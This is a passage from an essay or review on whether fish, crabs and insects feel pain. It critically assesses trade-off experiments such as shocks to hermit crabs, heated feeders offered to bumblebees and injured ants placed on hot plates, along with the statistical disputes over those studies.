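The weakest step is the one from people to fish. Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, reply that even if a certain structure is enough for consciousness, we still don't know whether a brain with 90% or 80% of that structure's properties could also be conscious. Reptiles have a cortex with three layers instead of a mammal's six, and birds have no layered cortex at all, though their forebrains may be as complex. Mason and Lavery think that a strict cortical test would therefore exclude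 birds. Key has accepted that birds have suitable circuits, so his criterion is a kind of wiring rather than the mammalian cortex itself. He then has to say which wiring is essential, and researchers on human consciousness have not agreed on that.

Different structures can also perform the same function, as gills and lungs both take up oxygen. In goldfish, damage to a part of the forebrain that anatomists compare with the mammalian amygdala disrupts learned avoidance, although the tissue looks quite different from a mammal's. The fish forebrain therefore performs some of the same functions as ours, though this doesn't show that it produces feelings. The reply defeats Key's inference from "no cortex" to "no pain", but leaves open whether fish feel pain.

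Key and Brown later suggested a better approach: identify the sequence of neural operations that feeling requires, then look for circuits in other species that could carry it out. Mason and Lavery find this sensible but very hard, because the sequence would have to come from studies of humans, whose brains may do more than feeling requires. Most researchers seem unsure whether fish feel pain. By Mason and Lavery's count, 83% of the 43 published responses to Key's article took no firm view on the question.

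In EKAH's *Fish. Nociception and pain*, a volume from the Swiss ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, a biologist and a philosopher conclude that at least some species, including trout, goldfish and zebrafish, can perceive pain, and that opponents must now provide evidence against it. Shifting the burden of proof may be wise when deciding how to treat fish, but it does not make the evidence for pain any stronger.

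### Small samples and failed repeats

In *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes and Aquatic Invertebrates*, Diggles and colleagues (2024) object that small studies, often from the same few laboratories, have had great influence even though other researchers have failed to repeat some of the findings. Their best example is the acid test. Newby and Stevens injected trout with acetic acid in 2008 and did not see the rocking and rubbing that Sneddon had reported.

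Sneddon replied that their method differed from hers. One difficult choice is whether to anaesthetise the fish before the injection. Experimenters who do so usually wait about half an hour and miss the first reactions. Those who do not may measure the stress of being held and injected. Differences like this can explain why a repeat failed, but they also mean the original result may hold only under narrow conditions. It would help if sceptics and believers agreed on a procedure in advance and ran it together with many more fish.

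The complaint is fair for the wariness of trout and even more so for the zebrafish chambers. It is a weaker objection to the general claim that injury changes fish behaviour for hours and that drugs reduce the change. Sneddon, Schroeder and Roque (2024), in *Pain management in zebrafish*, list several such changes, including reduced activity and altered use of space, and report that pain-relieving drugs prevent them. Larger samples would make the size of these effects clearer, but showing whether the fish felt anything would need a different kind of test.

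### Could a potato do it?

Mason and Lavery propose a way to test the markers. They gather responses from four groups that they presume to be unconscious and call "S.P.U.D. subjects": plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords cut off from the brain, decerebrate mammals and birds, and people who are asleep, anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. If any of these can produce a response, the response does not require feeling and should not count as evidence that fish feel pain. They note that a fish might show every response on their list and still not be sentient.

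There are many examples. Mimosa leaves close when touched, and react less to a lit match after a spray of lidocaine. Decerebrate cats can learn which of two tones predicts a shock, and relearn it when the experimenter swaps the tones. Thirsty people drink more after seeing happy faces than after seeing angry ones, even when the faces appear too briefly to notice. The right-hand column of the table below shows the test applied to the fish experiments.

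| Finding in fish | Nearest case without presumed feeling | Does the finding survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubbing and rocking after acid, less with morphine | Decerebrate rats lick and bite an injury, and morphine weakens their tail reflex | No |
| Leaving when a light predicts a net | Decerebrate cats learn that a tone predicts a shock | Probably not |
| Neglecting a new object after acid | Unnoticed pictures change how strongly people startle | Doubtful |
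| Feeding where shocks occurred, more when hungry | Decerebrate rats swallow more sugar when hungry | In part |
| Entering a bare chamber for a painkiller | Former opioid users pressed a lever for morphine too weak to feel | Largely, if others confirm it |

The goldfish result and the minnows' choice between patches still count as evidence of preferences, partly because a decerebrate rat that has been hurt in a place does not go back when the food there becomes worth more to it. The opioid users raise a worry about the painkiller test, because they worked for a drug whose effect they said they could not feel. But experimenters had told them what to do, whereas a zebrafish would have to learn for itself that one chamber brings relief.

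Mason and Lavery see more promise in abilities that the four groups seem to lack. People with blindsight can open their fingers to the right width for an object they do not see, but not if they have to wait two seconds after it appears. Holding information in mind may therefore need awareness, and so may learning an arbitrary new action for a reward. Decerebrate rats could not learn to climb onto a platform to get out of water, while rats that had lost only the cortex could. This suggests testing whether an injured fish can learn an unnatural action to get relief, or remember after a delay how bad each option was.

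More sophisticated abilities are not always better evidence that an animal has feelings. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish, will scrape their throats after seeing a coloured mark there in a mirror. Mason and Lavery point out that passing a mirror test may show that a fish is aware of what it sees and of its own body, but does not show whether anything feels good or bad to it.

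The test assumes that decerebrate animals feel nothing, which Merker disputes, and that people who are briefly unaware are a good guide to creatures that are never aware. It also considers each response separately. The mimosa reacts less after lidocaine, but it does not learn to avoid a place or trade safety for food. A trout does many of these things, and the combination may be better evidence than any one response, even if each can occur without feeling in some cases. Mason and Lavery would probably reply that decerebrate animals also combine many responses. Their test is most useful for deciding which experiments to do next, and a finding that fails it can still add a little evidence to a larger case.

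The two authors treat fish as sentient in their own work as a precaution, although they are not convinced that the evidence is strong. Some recent research starts from the assumption that fish are sentient. *Quantifying the welfare impact of air asphyxia in rainbow trout slaughter for policy and practice* (Schuck-Paim and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a trout left to die in air endures about ten minutes of moderate to intense pain. This estimate can help compare methods of slaughter, but it isn't further evidence that trout feel pain, because the calculation assumes that they do.

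### How many of the conditions fish meet

Fish meet the central processing condition. How long ago a goldfish last ate affects how it responds to a shock, and only its nervous system can combine the two kinds of information. There is also reasonable evidence of graded weighing, because stronger shocks and longer fasts had opposite effects on the goldfish's behavior. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rats trading cold against sweetness.

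Choice by remembered value is the better supported of the more demanding conditions. After meeting a predator in one patch, the minnows accepted that patch only when it offered more food, and goldfish still avoided a shock zone a day later. None of the four main experiments tests whether fish represent what they want. A goldfish might return to the shock zone because it wants the food, or because hunger strengthens a habit of going there. An outcome devaluation test, like the one with rats and levers, could distinguish these two explanations.

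Felt valence remains the most disputed point. Farnsworth and Elwood think all vertebrates probably feel pain, because they believe vertebrates can choose among predicted outcomes. The goldfish and minnow results give that view some support, and the cortex argument does not refute it. It seems more likely than not that at least some fish feel pain, but the inference is much less secure than it is for rats. A well-controlled painkiller experiment, with enough fish and no drug in the water when they choose, would strengthen that inference more than another report of rubbing or rocking.

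## Crabs: electric shock against a good shell

Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens by living in empty snail shells. Giving up a shell is dangerous because a crab without one is easy prey. The experiments on fish mostly varied how hungry the fish were or what company they had. With a hermit crab, an experimenter can vary how much the crab values the shell it must give up to escape a shock, because crabs clearly prefer some shells to others.

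### How a crab judges a shell

A good shell protects a crab from predators and strong currents, but a heavy one takes energy to carry. Crabs outgrow their shells and good shells are scarce, so many crabs live in shells that are damaged, too small or from a species they like less. The shell a crab wears is therefore often not the one it would prefer.

*Hermit crabs, shells, and sentience* (Elwood, 2022) describes how a crab inspects an empty shell. It looks at the shell from a distance, runs its claws over the outside and puts them into the opening. It may move in while keeping hold of its old shell, inspect the old one again and move back. Circumstances also affect the choice. Crabs that smelled a shell-peeling predator chose large, loose shells they could withdraw deeply into, while crabs that smelled a shell-crushing predator chose small, light ones they could run faster in. Hermit crabs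 also move to shells that match the colour of their background.

Neil and Elwood sealed the openings of some shells, so that crabs could examine them only from outside, and timed how long the crabs kept investigating. Crabs persisted longer with a shell of the right size than with one far too small, and gave up sooner if their own shell already fitted well.

### Shocks inside the shell

In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, Elwood and Appel (2009) gave crabs small electric shocks through wires fitted inside their shells. Some crabs were in periwinkle shells (*Littorina*), which they prefer, and others were in top shells (*Gibbula*). The shock was always 8 volts. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer left periwinkle shells than top shells.

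In a companion study, Appel and Elwood raised the voltage until the crabs came out. On average, crabs left top shells at 15.0 volts and periwinkle shells at 17.7. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, a review of the evidence on crabs, lobsters and shrimps, point out that the result is statistically fragile. Appel and Elwood reported a probability of 0.0465, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Counting differences in both directions would have given 0.093. The experiment at 8 volts supports the same conclusion without this problem.

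Another weakness of both experiments is that the two kinds of shell differ in shape, so one may pass on more of the shock. If crabs in top shells felt a stronger current at the same voltage, they would leave sooner even if they didn't care which shell they had. Appel and Elwood's results are some evidence against this, because the kind of shell had no detectable effect on the voltage at which crabs first reacted. If the periwinkle shell weakened the shock, crabs in it should also have first reacted at a higher voltage. Measuring the current that reaches the abdomen would be a better check.

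### After the shock

Most of the crabs in the 8-volt experiment stayed in their shells. When Elwood and Appel then offered them an empty shell, they were more likely to approach and enter it than crabs that had worn wired shells without being shocked. They also approached sooner and probed the opening fewer times before moving in. Crabs whose shells are too small inspect new shells in the same hurried way, so the shock seems to have affected the crabs much as a bad fit does.

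This change can last. In Appel and Elwood's *Gender differences, responsiveness and memory of a potentially painful event* (2009), shocked crabs still responded differently to a new shell offered after a delay, in some cases a whole day, which is longer than any reflex lasts. But the crabs may not have learned anything about the particular shell. An injury or shock can make an animal more reactive in general. Crump and colleagues note that this effect, called sensitisation, occurs even in jellyfish and sea anemones. An experimenter could distinguish sensitisation from a learned dislike of the shell by shocking crabs in one shell, moving half of them to another of the same quality, and then offering all of them a third. If the crabs had come to dislike the shell they were shocked in, only those still wearing it should be eager to leave.

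Some of the crabs that left their shells behaved as though they were looking for the cause of the shock. They felt around inside the empty shell with their claws, and a few rapped it with their abdomens, which a crab normally does to drive another crab out. Elwood once saw a large crab jerk violently after moving into a shell that still held a very small crab, then come out and search the inside. A shocked crab might similarly be mistaking the shock for an intruder and trying to evict it. Or it may rap automatically whenever something disturbs its abdomen.

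### The smell of a predator

Magee and Elwood (2016), in *Trade-offs between predator avoidance and electric shock avoidance in hermit crabs*, varied the water instead of the shell, to avoid the problem of shell shape. They gave crabs increasingly strong shocks in plain water, in water that smelled of a predatory shore crab, and in water that smelled of mussels. A crab that leaves its shell near a predator takes a greater risk, so it should tolerate stronger shocks before leaving.

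The predator's smell made crabs less likely to leave their shells, even at 25 volts. However, the crabs that did leave came out at about the same voltage whatever they smelled. This result does not match Brown and Birch's summary that the smell raised the voltage needed to make crabs leave.

The lack of a difference in average leaving voltage is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it seems, because the average leaves out crabs that never leave their shells. Suppose that five crabs would leave at 12, 15, 18, 21 and 24 volts, an average of 18, and that the shocks stop at 25. If the predator's smell raises every crab's limit by 5 volts, only three crabs will leave, at 17, 20 and 23 volts, an average of 20. The real change of 5 volts would then look like a change of 2, which a small experiment could easily miss.

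The mussel results are more damaging. A weak smell of mussels did not keep crabs in their shells, but an undiluted smell had the same effect as the predator's, at a strength far beyond what crabs would meet in nature. Mussels are possible food for a hermit crab, not a threat, so fear cannot easily explain both results. Perhaps any overpowering smell makes crabs less active. If so, the shore crab's smell may have kept them in their shells for the same reason. Measuring how much unshocked crabs move in each kind of water would help to test this.

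Magee and Elwood still conclude that crabs trade the shock off against the danger. Their results show that something besides the shock affects whether a crab leaves, but this could happen without the crab weighing one against the other. Crump and colleagues observe that even sea anemones, which have no central nervous system, have reflexes that another stimulus can suppress. Taking all the hermit crab experiments together, they have only medium confidence that the crabs make motivational trade-offs.

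### Bright light or a shock in the dark

Shore crabs are distant relatives of hermit crabs and do not carry shells. By day they hide under rocks from gulls and other predators that hunt by sight. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, report a 2008 experiment that tested how shore crabs trade off this need for cover against avoiding shock. Sixty crabs each had 20 two-minute trials in a tank that was half lit and half covered by a dark shelter. Each of six groups of ten crabs had a different combination of light (bright or dim) and shock on entering the shelter (none, 6 volts or 12 volts).

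In the first trial, 57 of the 60 crabs entered the shelter. Over the following trials, crabs entered less often if they had received stronger shocks, and more often if the light was bright. Both effects were still clear in the last five trials. The crabs chose before any shock arrived, so they were using what they had learned earlier, as the minnows did when they avoided the patch where they had met a model predator.

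Barr and Elwood call this a trade-off, but some of their results fit that description poorly. Crabs in dim light came to use the shelter less even if they never received a shock. Barr and Elwood suggest that handling may have put them off, since the experimenter picked up every crab after each trial and being lifted out of a shelter may be worse than being lifted from the open. Light changed how much crabs used the shelter with or without a shock, so this effect does not show that light changed their response to the shock. Light also had no clear effect on whether crabs left the shelter after a shock. Four of 30 left in dim light and two of 30 in bright light.

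A direct test is to check whether the effect of the shock depended on the light, which statisticians call an interaction. There was an interaction over all 20 trials, but it does not match the paper's abstract, which reports the greatest reduction from strong shocks in dim light. In the detailed results, crabs in dim light seldom entered at any voltage, and the shock made a marked difference only in bright light. The interaction may also be less certain than it looks, because the reported calculation appears to use how much individual crabs varied over time, when a comparison between groups should use how much the crabs differed from one another. In the last five trials, where the calculation does not have this problem, there was no significant interaction.

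A crab could trade off shock against darkness without the data showing an interaction between light and shock. If it subtracted the harm of the shock from the benefit of darkness, light and shock could have separate effects on its choice. But two independent tendencies, to flee light and to avoid a place where shocks occur, could produce the same pattern. The experiment is good evidence that light and shock both affect the same choice, but much weaker evidence about how the crab combines them.

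The shocked crabs also took longer to enter the shelter, and they pressed against the walls of the tank or tried to climb them. Barr and Elwood see this as a possible sign of anxiety. They admit that a shock near the hind leg might have made walking harder, but a crab trying to climb out seems able to move.

Shore crabs can also learn which of two dark shelters delivers shocks and avoid it (Magee and Elwood, 2013, *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning*). In a later experiment that presented the alternatives one after the other, crabs did not learn to distinguish them, although they still reduced their exposure to shock. Their learning may therefore depend on having both options available at once.

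### From trade-offs to pain

Elwood's reasoning about these experiments runs as follows.

1. A reflex response to a shock should be the same whatever else the animal needs.
2. Crabs respond differently to a shock depending on the shell they have or the light outside the shelter.
3. They must therefore combine information about the shock with information about other things, which is more than a reflex does.
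4. Pain would be useful to such an animal, because it gives a lasting reason to avoid harm that the animal can balance against other needs.
5. The results are therefore what we would expect if crabs feel pain.

Elwood applies the same idea to fights. A hermit crab that wants another crab's shell grips that shell and repeatedly bangs its own against it, and the defender eventually lets go. He suggests that the defender finds the banging unpleasant but puts up with more of it to keep a better shell. In one experiment, defenders gave up sooner when their shells had sand glued inside, where the attacker could not detect it. The defender's own assessment of its shell therefore seems to affect how long it holds on, though the sand might also have loosened its grip.

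The first three steps are sound if "reflex" means a fixed response. They rule out the view that a given shock always produces the same movement in a crab. The argument is weakest where it infers that crabs feel pain from the fact that pain would be useful to them. An unfelt signal could also last for a day and compete with other needs. Elwood recognises part of this, since he and his colleagues describe their results as consistent with pain, not as proof of it.

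A rival account explains the behaviour by competing drives. A good shell strengthens the crab's tendency to hold on, a shock strengthens its tendency to get out, and the crab acts on whichever is stronger. Crabs would then leave better shells only at higher voltages, without having to represent the shell or feel the shock. Even if electric shocks are new to crabs, they need not work out a response for themselves. Small animals sometimes get into shells, as one did with Elwood's large crab, and natural selection could have produced a general rule to leave when the disturbance is bad enough and to tolerate more of it in a good shell.

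### Does the crab represent its shell?

According to Brown and Birch, hermit crabs seem to weigh the shock against an abstract representation of shell quality that combines fit, weight, colour and other features. If they are right, crabs have represented preferences. But the shock experiments varied only the species of shell, and the evidence that crabs combine many features comes mostly from experiments without shocks. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers could change one feature at a time, such as fit or colour, and check whether each affects how strong a shock the crab accepts.

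Some support comes from a different kind of hardship. When Gorman and colleagues clamped shells in place, crabs took longer to abandon shells that fitted well than shells that were much too small, and longer to abandon intact shells than damaged ones. The trapped crabs often stayed for more than an hour, while crabs buried in sediment, which could suffocate them, left within minutes. A shell's worth thus affects how long a crab tolerates being trapped, how hard it fights, and how long it works at a sealed opening. A single overall estimate of that worth would explain all three more simply than a separate connection for each. But the estimate might be only the strength of a drive, like the wasp's "motivation" to stay on a patch.

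Mistakes would be better evidence that crabs represent shells. In 1968 Kinosita and Okajima lengthened the claws of land hermit crabs with wax. The crabs then became less likely to enter shells that would have suited them, apparently because they measure shells with their claws and now judged these too small. Such a crab is like Fred, who wants the diamond but asks for the wrong box. It wants a shell that fits, and someone who knew the shell's true size could help by offering the one it had rejected.

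A sceptic could argue that the wax only interfered with a rule such as "reject the shell if the claws don't go in far enough", and that the crab is no more mistaken than a bacterium that swims towards something it can't digest. But a crab has other ways to check. Once inside a new shell, it feels how the shell fits its abdomen and can move back if the old one was better. Its claws also grow at different rates from its body, so the same claw movement means different things at different ages. Elwood presumes that crabs adjust to this by associating claw movements with how a shell later turns out to fit. If so, waxed crabs that live in shells for a while should learn to judge them correctly again. A crab that did this would be keeping track of the fit and using its claws only as a clue to it.

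Crabs may represent shells without being able to plan. When Krieger and colleagues put land hermit crabs in a chamber with a small exit, many took a normally less preferred shell that would fit through it, and Elwood sees some forward planning in this. *Shelled shut-ins* (2026) tested *Pagurus bernhardus*, the species used in the shock experiments, on an escape task and found no evidence of planning or insight. These crabs were more likely to escape when they did not have to change shells, and the order of their actions did not suggest that they were deliberately examining the parts of the problem. The species differ, so the results need not conflict. The second study is still a reason not to credit the shocked crabs with much foresight, though wanting a shell that fits requires much less than planning an escape.

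### Which of the conditions crabs meet

Crabs very probably meet the central processing condition. Sight, touch and smell all affect a hermit crab's choice of shell, and crab brains have regions that combine information from different senses. Crump and colleagues found no direct evidence of nerve pathways that would carry damage signals to those regions, but the shore crabs could hardly have learned to avoid the shelter without some such connection.

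The evidence for graded weighing is weak. The hermit crab experiments compared only two kinds of shell, the difference in voltage is uncertain, and the mussels are a problem for the predator experiment. Nobody has found in crabs anything like the smooth surface that Balasko and Cabanac found in rats. A similar experiment on crabs would use several grades of shell and several voltages, and would follow individual crabs to see whether the voltage each one tolerates rises with the quality of its shell.

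The evidence that crabs choose by remembered value is better. It comes mainly from shore crabs, which avoided the shelter where they had been shocked before they felt a shock in that trial. There is more evidence that hermit crabs represent the thing they want than that fish do, though little of it comes from the shock experiments. Hermit crabs compare shells, remember ones they have rejected, and seem able to misjudge whether a shell fits.

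It remains unclear whether crabs feel pain, although British law now recognises decapods as sentient. Shore crabs that received shocks had more lactate in their blood, a sign of stress, than unshocked crabs that had moved about in similar ways, but stress can occur without pain. In 2011, Barr and Elwood gave shore crabs morphine, expecting that it might make them more willing to enter a shelter where they received shocks. It made them less willing, probably because the drug left them limp. Crump and colleagues found no evidence that any decapod seeks out a painkiller when injured. If an injured crab learned to give up a good shell for a worse one containing a local anaesthetic, that would be stronger evidence that crabs feel pain than any shock experiment has provided so far.

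## Bees and ants: heat against sugar, and the dispute over the data

Bumblebees allow a finer test than hermit crabs, which felt the shock while deciding whether to leave their shells. Bees readily learn which colour of flower gives the best nectar, so an experimenter can mark feeders with colours, vary the sugar in steps, and see whether a bee will head for a hot feeder if it offers enough sugar.

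### Four feeders and two colours

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) let one worker at a time out of her nest box into an arena with four feeders, two marked pink and two yellow. For each bee, the feeders of one colour always held a 40% sucrose solution, and the feeders of the other colour held 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. They swapped the colours between bees so that a preference for either colour could not explain the results.

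Every bee first made five to ten trips with all the feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, the experimenters heated the pads beneath the 40% feeders of the first colour to 55 °C and let the bee forage again. A bee in the 10% group now had to choose between 40% sugar at a heated feeder and 10% sugar at an unheated one, while a bee in the 40% group could get the same sugar without the heat.

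The bees avoided the hot feeders when the cool ones offered equally strong sugar. In the group with 40% sucrose at every feeder, the share of feeding visits to the feeders that were heated fell from half before heating to 30% afterwards. Across the other groups, the weaker the sugar at the cool feeders, the more often the bees fed at the hot ones.

A bee cannot tell how strong an unscented sugar solution is without tasting it, so bees that relied on taste alone would often have landed and left without feeding on every trip. Such landings averaged 2.45 on the first trip and 1.09 on the last, so the bees had apparently learned what to expect from a feeder's colour or position. They were choosing by remembered value, as the rats did when they set out through the freezing maze. Bees process colour in the brain, so a local circuit that reacts to heat in a leg could not have produced the choice.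 The evidence of remembered value is better for sugar than for heat, because a bee might feel some warmth from a pad at 55 °C just before she lands.

Each bee was tested on only one sugar contrast, so the gradual increase in visits to the hot feeders appears between groups of bees, not within any one bee. As with the rats and the saccharin, the smooth average could come from individual bees that each switch abruptly at a different point.

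### A fixed penalty for heat

A process much simpler than weighing heat against sugar can produce the bumblebees' apparent trade-off. This is easiest to see with log-odds. If a bee chooses the hot feeder with probability *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance, and log-odds of 3 mean about 95%.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that sweeter sugar adds up to 3 to the log-odds of choosing a feeder, and that heat always subtracts 2.

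| What the sugar adds | Choice of the feeder when cool | Choice of the feeder when hot | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (much sweeter than the alternative) | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 38 points |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0 (equally sweet) | 50% | 12% | 38 points |

These imaginary bees accept the heat far more readily when the sugar is better, although the penalty for heat is always the same. Heat lowers the feeder's percentage by 22 points when its sugar is much sweeter and by 38 when the sugar is equal. The drop is smaller with sweeter sugar because percentages cannot rise above 100, which compresses differences near the top.

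In statistical terms, these data contain no interaction between heat and sugar on the log-odds scale. There would be an interaction if heat subtracted 1 from the log-odds when the sugar was much sweeter and 3 when it was equal. Choice of the feeder would then fall from 95% to 88% in the first case and from 50% to 5% in the second.

In *Motivational trade-offs as evidence for sentience in bees*, Read and Nityananda (2026) critique the bumblebee experiment using signal detection theory, which treats a choice as a comparison between noisy signals. Even a microbe with hard-wired responses to heat and sugar could appear to trade one for the other, so they set two requirements for a trade-off that bears on sentience. The animal must rely on internal representations, not just on what it is sensing at the time, and the data must show a statistically significant interaction. They accept that the bees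 meet the first requirement, because the bees chose by colour without sensing the sugar.

Requiring an interaction is a good way to rule out one simple mechanism, but it is a poor definition of weighing. If rats weighed food against cold by simple addition, as Cabanac supposes, and the sum set the log-odds of their choices, they would show no interaction. A person who would always pay two pounds to avoid a wet walk, whatever is in the shop, also has a fixed price for getting wet. An AI that watched bees with a fixed penalty for heat could still learn how much sugar makes up for it, though it could not learn from that pattern whether the bees do anything cleverer than adding.

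### The exchange in *Animal Behaviour*

In 2022, Gibbons and colleagues reported an interaction, with a probability (P) of 0.039 that chance alone would produce one at least as large. Read and Nityananda re-analysed the same data and found no support for the paper's conclusions. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues replied in the same volume of the journal in 2026 with *Reassessment confirms motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumble bees*.

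Part of the dispute is about which bees to count. Gibbons and colleagues left out bees that showed no significant preference for the sweeter feeders before any heating, reasoning that a bee which had not learned the difference in sugar had nothing to weigh against the heat. The critics complained that this removed nearly a third of the bees, while the reply gives the figure as nine of 41, or about 22%. Both may be fair, because none of the ten bees in the equal-sugar group failed the test, so all nine came from the other 31, or 29% of them. The exclusions matter little in the model that Gibbons and colleagues defend, because the interaction remains when all 41 bees are included (P = 0.037).

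A more consequential disagreement concerns how much bees differ from one another. The critics' simpler model allows each bee her own starting preference but assumes that heat shifts every bee's preference by the same amount. In that model, the interaction ran in the opposite direction, and it disappeared when the critics removed one bee, number 40. Gibbons and colleagues also let each bee react differently to heat. In their model, the interaction remains significant without bee 40 (P = 0.041). They also point out that the critics had criticized a non-final version of the model, partly because the 2022 paper had mistakenly printed that version's result. The corrected value is P = 0.033.

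The reply is persuasive on this point. In the model it defends, the variance in bees' reactions to heat is 7.02, compared with 0.013 for their starting preferences. That is a standard deviation of about 2.6 in log-odds for reactions to heat, larger than the whole heat penalty in the worked example. Some bees must have avoided the hot feeders while others hardly minded them. A model that assumes all bees react alike fits such data badly, and every standard measure of fit in the reply favours the more flexible model.

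The better fit shows that bees differ, but it does not show that the interaction is real. In a second response, *Revised models still do not show evidence for motivational trade-offs modulating nociception*, Read and Nityananda (2026) maintain that the revised models do not supply the evidence either. They used no new data, and more analysis of the same 41 bees may never settle the dispute. After the exclusions, only 22 bees remain in the three groups with unequal sugar, or about seven in each. A P value between 0.03 and 0.05 is modest support for any claim, and the support is weaker when a different model reverses the direction of the effect.

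Even if the interaction between heat and sugar is reliable, learning could explain it, because the heated phase always came second. If the bees had learned the sugar concentrations more thoroughly by then, sugar would have influenced them more strongly, and the heat would appear to have changed how they valued it. A control group that foraged through two unheated phases would show how large this effect is.

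Random visits could also produce an interaction. The experimenters refilled a feeder only after the bee had emptied it and landed on another, so the bees had some reason to move around. Suppose that one visit in ten is random and the other nine follow the fixed penalty of 2. Heat would then appear to subtract about 1.4 when the sugar is much sweeter and 1.7 when it is equal. Gibbons and colleagues report an interaction in the same direction, but here it would appear even though the bees' valuation of heat stays the same.

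### Water in the feeders

Gibbons and colleagues also rely on a separate memory test. They trained bees on feeders with 10% and 40% sucrose, or with 40% in both, and heated one of the 40% types in a second phase as before. They then replaced all the feeders with unheated ones that held only water, keeping the colours and positions the same, so the bees could choose only from memory.

This is close to the memory-based test that Brown and Birch recommend. If heat drove bees away only by hurting them at the time, its influence should vanish once the feeders were cool. But according to the reply, bees that had been able to get equal sugar elsewhere still avoided the colour that had been hot, while bees whose alternative had been weak still preferred that colour.

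The statistical evidence for that claim is weak. Gibbons and colleagues compared choices in the memory test with choices when heat and sugar were present, found no significant difference, and concluded that the two patterns match. But the test used only about ten bees, split between two sugar conditions, and small samples often miss real differences. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time would pass as fair in about 85% of ten-toss tests. In one comparison, for bees whose alternative was 10% sucrose, the difference from the original experiment was nearly significant (P = 0.07). It would be more convincing to show directly that the 10% group went to the formerly hot colour more than the 40% group did, with enough bees to estimate the difference.

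### A burnt antenna

Many writers have claimed that insects don't tend their injuries, and sceptics have treated this as evidence that insects feel no pain. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested the claim in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. They touched some bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65 °C, touched others with an unheated probe, and left the rest untouched. For the first two minutes, the burnt bees directed their grooming at the burnt antenna, and they groomed it more than the bees in the other two groups did.

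The unheated probe is an important control, because bees often clean their antennae and might do so after any contact. The result disproves the old generalisation, at least for bumblebees, but it is much weaker evidence of pain. Decerebrate rats lick and bite an injury, so attention to the right part of the body does not require a forebrain, and two minutes is short enough for a reflex that fades slowly. The grooming would be harder to explain as a reflex if the bee gave it up for good food, or resumed it once she was safe in the nest.

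### Ants on a hot plate

Injuries can also change how an animal responds days later. After an injury, people may develop allodynia, which is pain from things that do not normally hurt, such as mild warmth. They may also develop hyperalgesia, which is more pain than usual from things that do hurt. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) looked for signs of both in the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*.

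The researchers first tested which temperatures ants avoid. Given a choice between a surface at room temperature and one at 32 °C, ants spent about 55% of their time on the warmer side. When the warmer side was at 38 °C, they spent 39% of their time there, because they entered it as often as they entered the cooler side but left sooner.

In the main experiment, the experimenters anaesthetised 300 ants. They cut the foot off the middle left leg of 100 ants, burned the same foot in another 100 with a soldering iron at 150 °C, and only handled the foot in the rest. They put the ants on a hot plate 20 minutes, 24 hours and 96 hours later, and raised the temperature in steps to 42 °C. Ants that hurt more should speed up at a lower temperature. The table gives the temperature at which each group first moved significantly faster, or for significantly more of the time, than it did between 30 and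 34 °C.

| Measure | Time after anaesthetic | Handled only | Foot cut off | Foot burned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 minutes | 38 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |
| Speed | 24 hours | 38 °C | 38 °C | 40 °C |
| Speed | 96 hours | 38 °C | 36 °C | 40 °C |
| Time spent moving | 20 minutes | 38 °C | 36 °C | 36 °C |
| Time spent moving | 24 hours | 38 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |
| Time spent moving | 96 hours | 40 °C | 38 °C | 38 °C |

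By the fourth day, the ants that had lost a foot were reacting at a lower temperature than the uninjured ones on both measures. Vorjans and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting allodynia. If anything, losing a foot should make an ant less sensitive, so the loss of sensation cannot easily explain the result. The evidence for hyperalgesia was less consistent, because above 38 °C these ants' speed rose more steeply than the uninjured ants' speed at 24 hours, but not at 96.

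The results for the burned ants were confusing. These ants sped up later than the uninjured ants, which is the opposite of allodynia, but spent more time moving at a lower temperature. This may be because the burn damaged them too badly. Thirty of the 100 burned ants died within four days, compared with 13 uninjured ants and 15 that had lost a foot. In a preliminary experiment, a fifth of burned ants still limped after a day.

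Some of the apparent allodynia comes from changes in the uninjured ants. Measured by time spent moving, the ants without a foot reacted at 38 °C on both the first and fourth days, and the gap opened because the uninjured ants went from 38 to 40 °C. Comparing thresholds also raises a statistical problem much like the one in the bees' memory test. If one group's response at 36 °C is significant and another group's is not, the two groups need not differ significantly from each other. A direct comparison of the groups at 36 °C would be better evidence.

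Research on fruit flies makes lasting hypersensitivity in ants plausible. Vorjans and colleagues describe work in which flies that had lost a leg still tried to escape from harmless warmth up to three weeks later. The injury had killed nerve cells that normally damp down the escape circuit. Those cells lie in the ventral nerve cord, roughly the insect equivalent of our spinal cord, so the sensitivity itself may not need a brain, although flies without a head could not complete the escape. This limits what we can infer about feeling, since Grau's rats also showed lasting changes after shocks that their brains never registered.

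Hypersensitivity is not a preference either. An ant that starts hurrying at 36 °C instead of 38 °C may dislike warmth more than before, or its escape circuit may have become easier to trigger. Vorjans and colleagues suggest testing whether painkillers restore normal behaviour and whether injured ants learn to prefer a place that brings relief. The second test would give much better evidence of what the ants want.

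### Control from the brain

A soldier may not notice a wound until the battle is over. In mammals, nerve cells that run down from the brain can weaken or strengthen damage signals in the spinal cord. This is called descending control. Gibbons, Sarlak and Chittka (2022), in *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, argue that insects probably have something similar.

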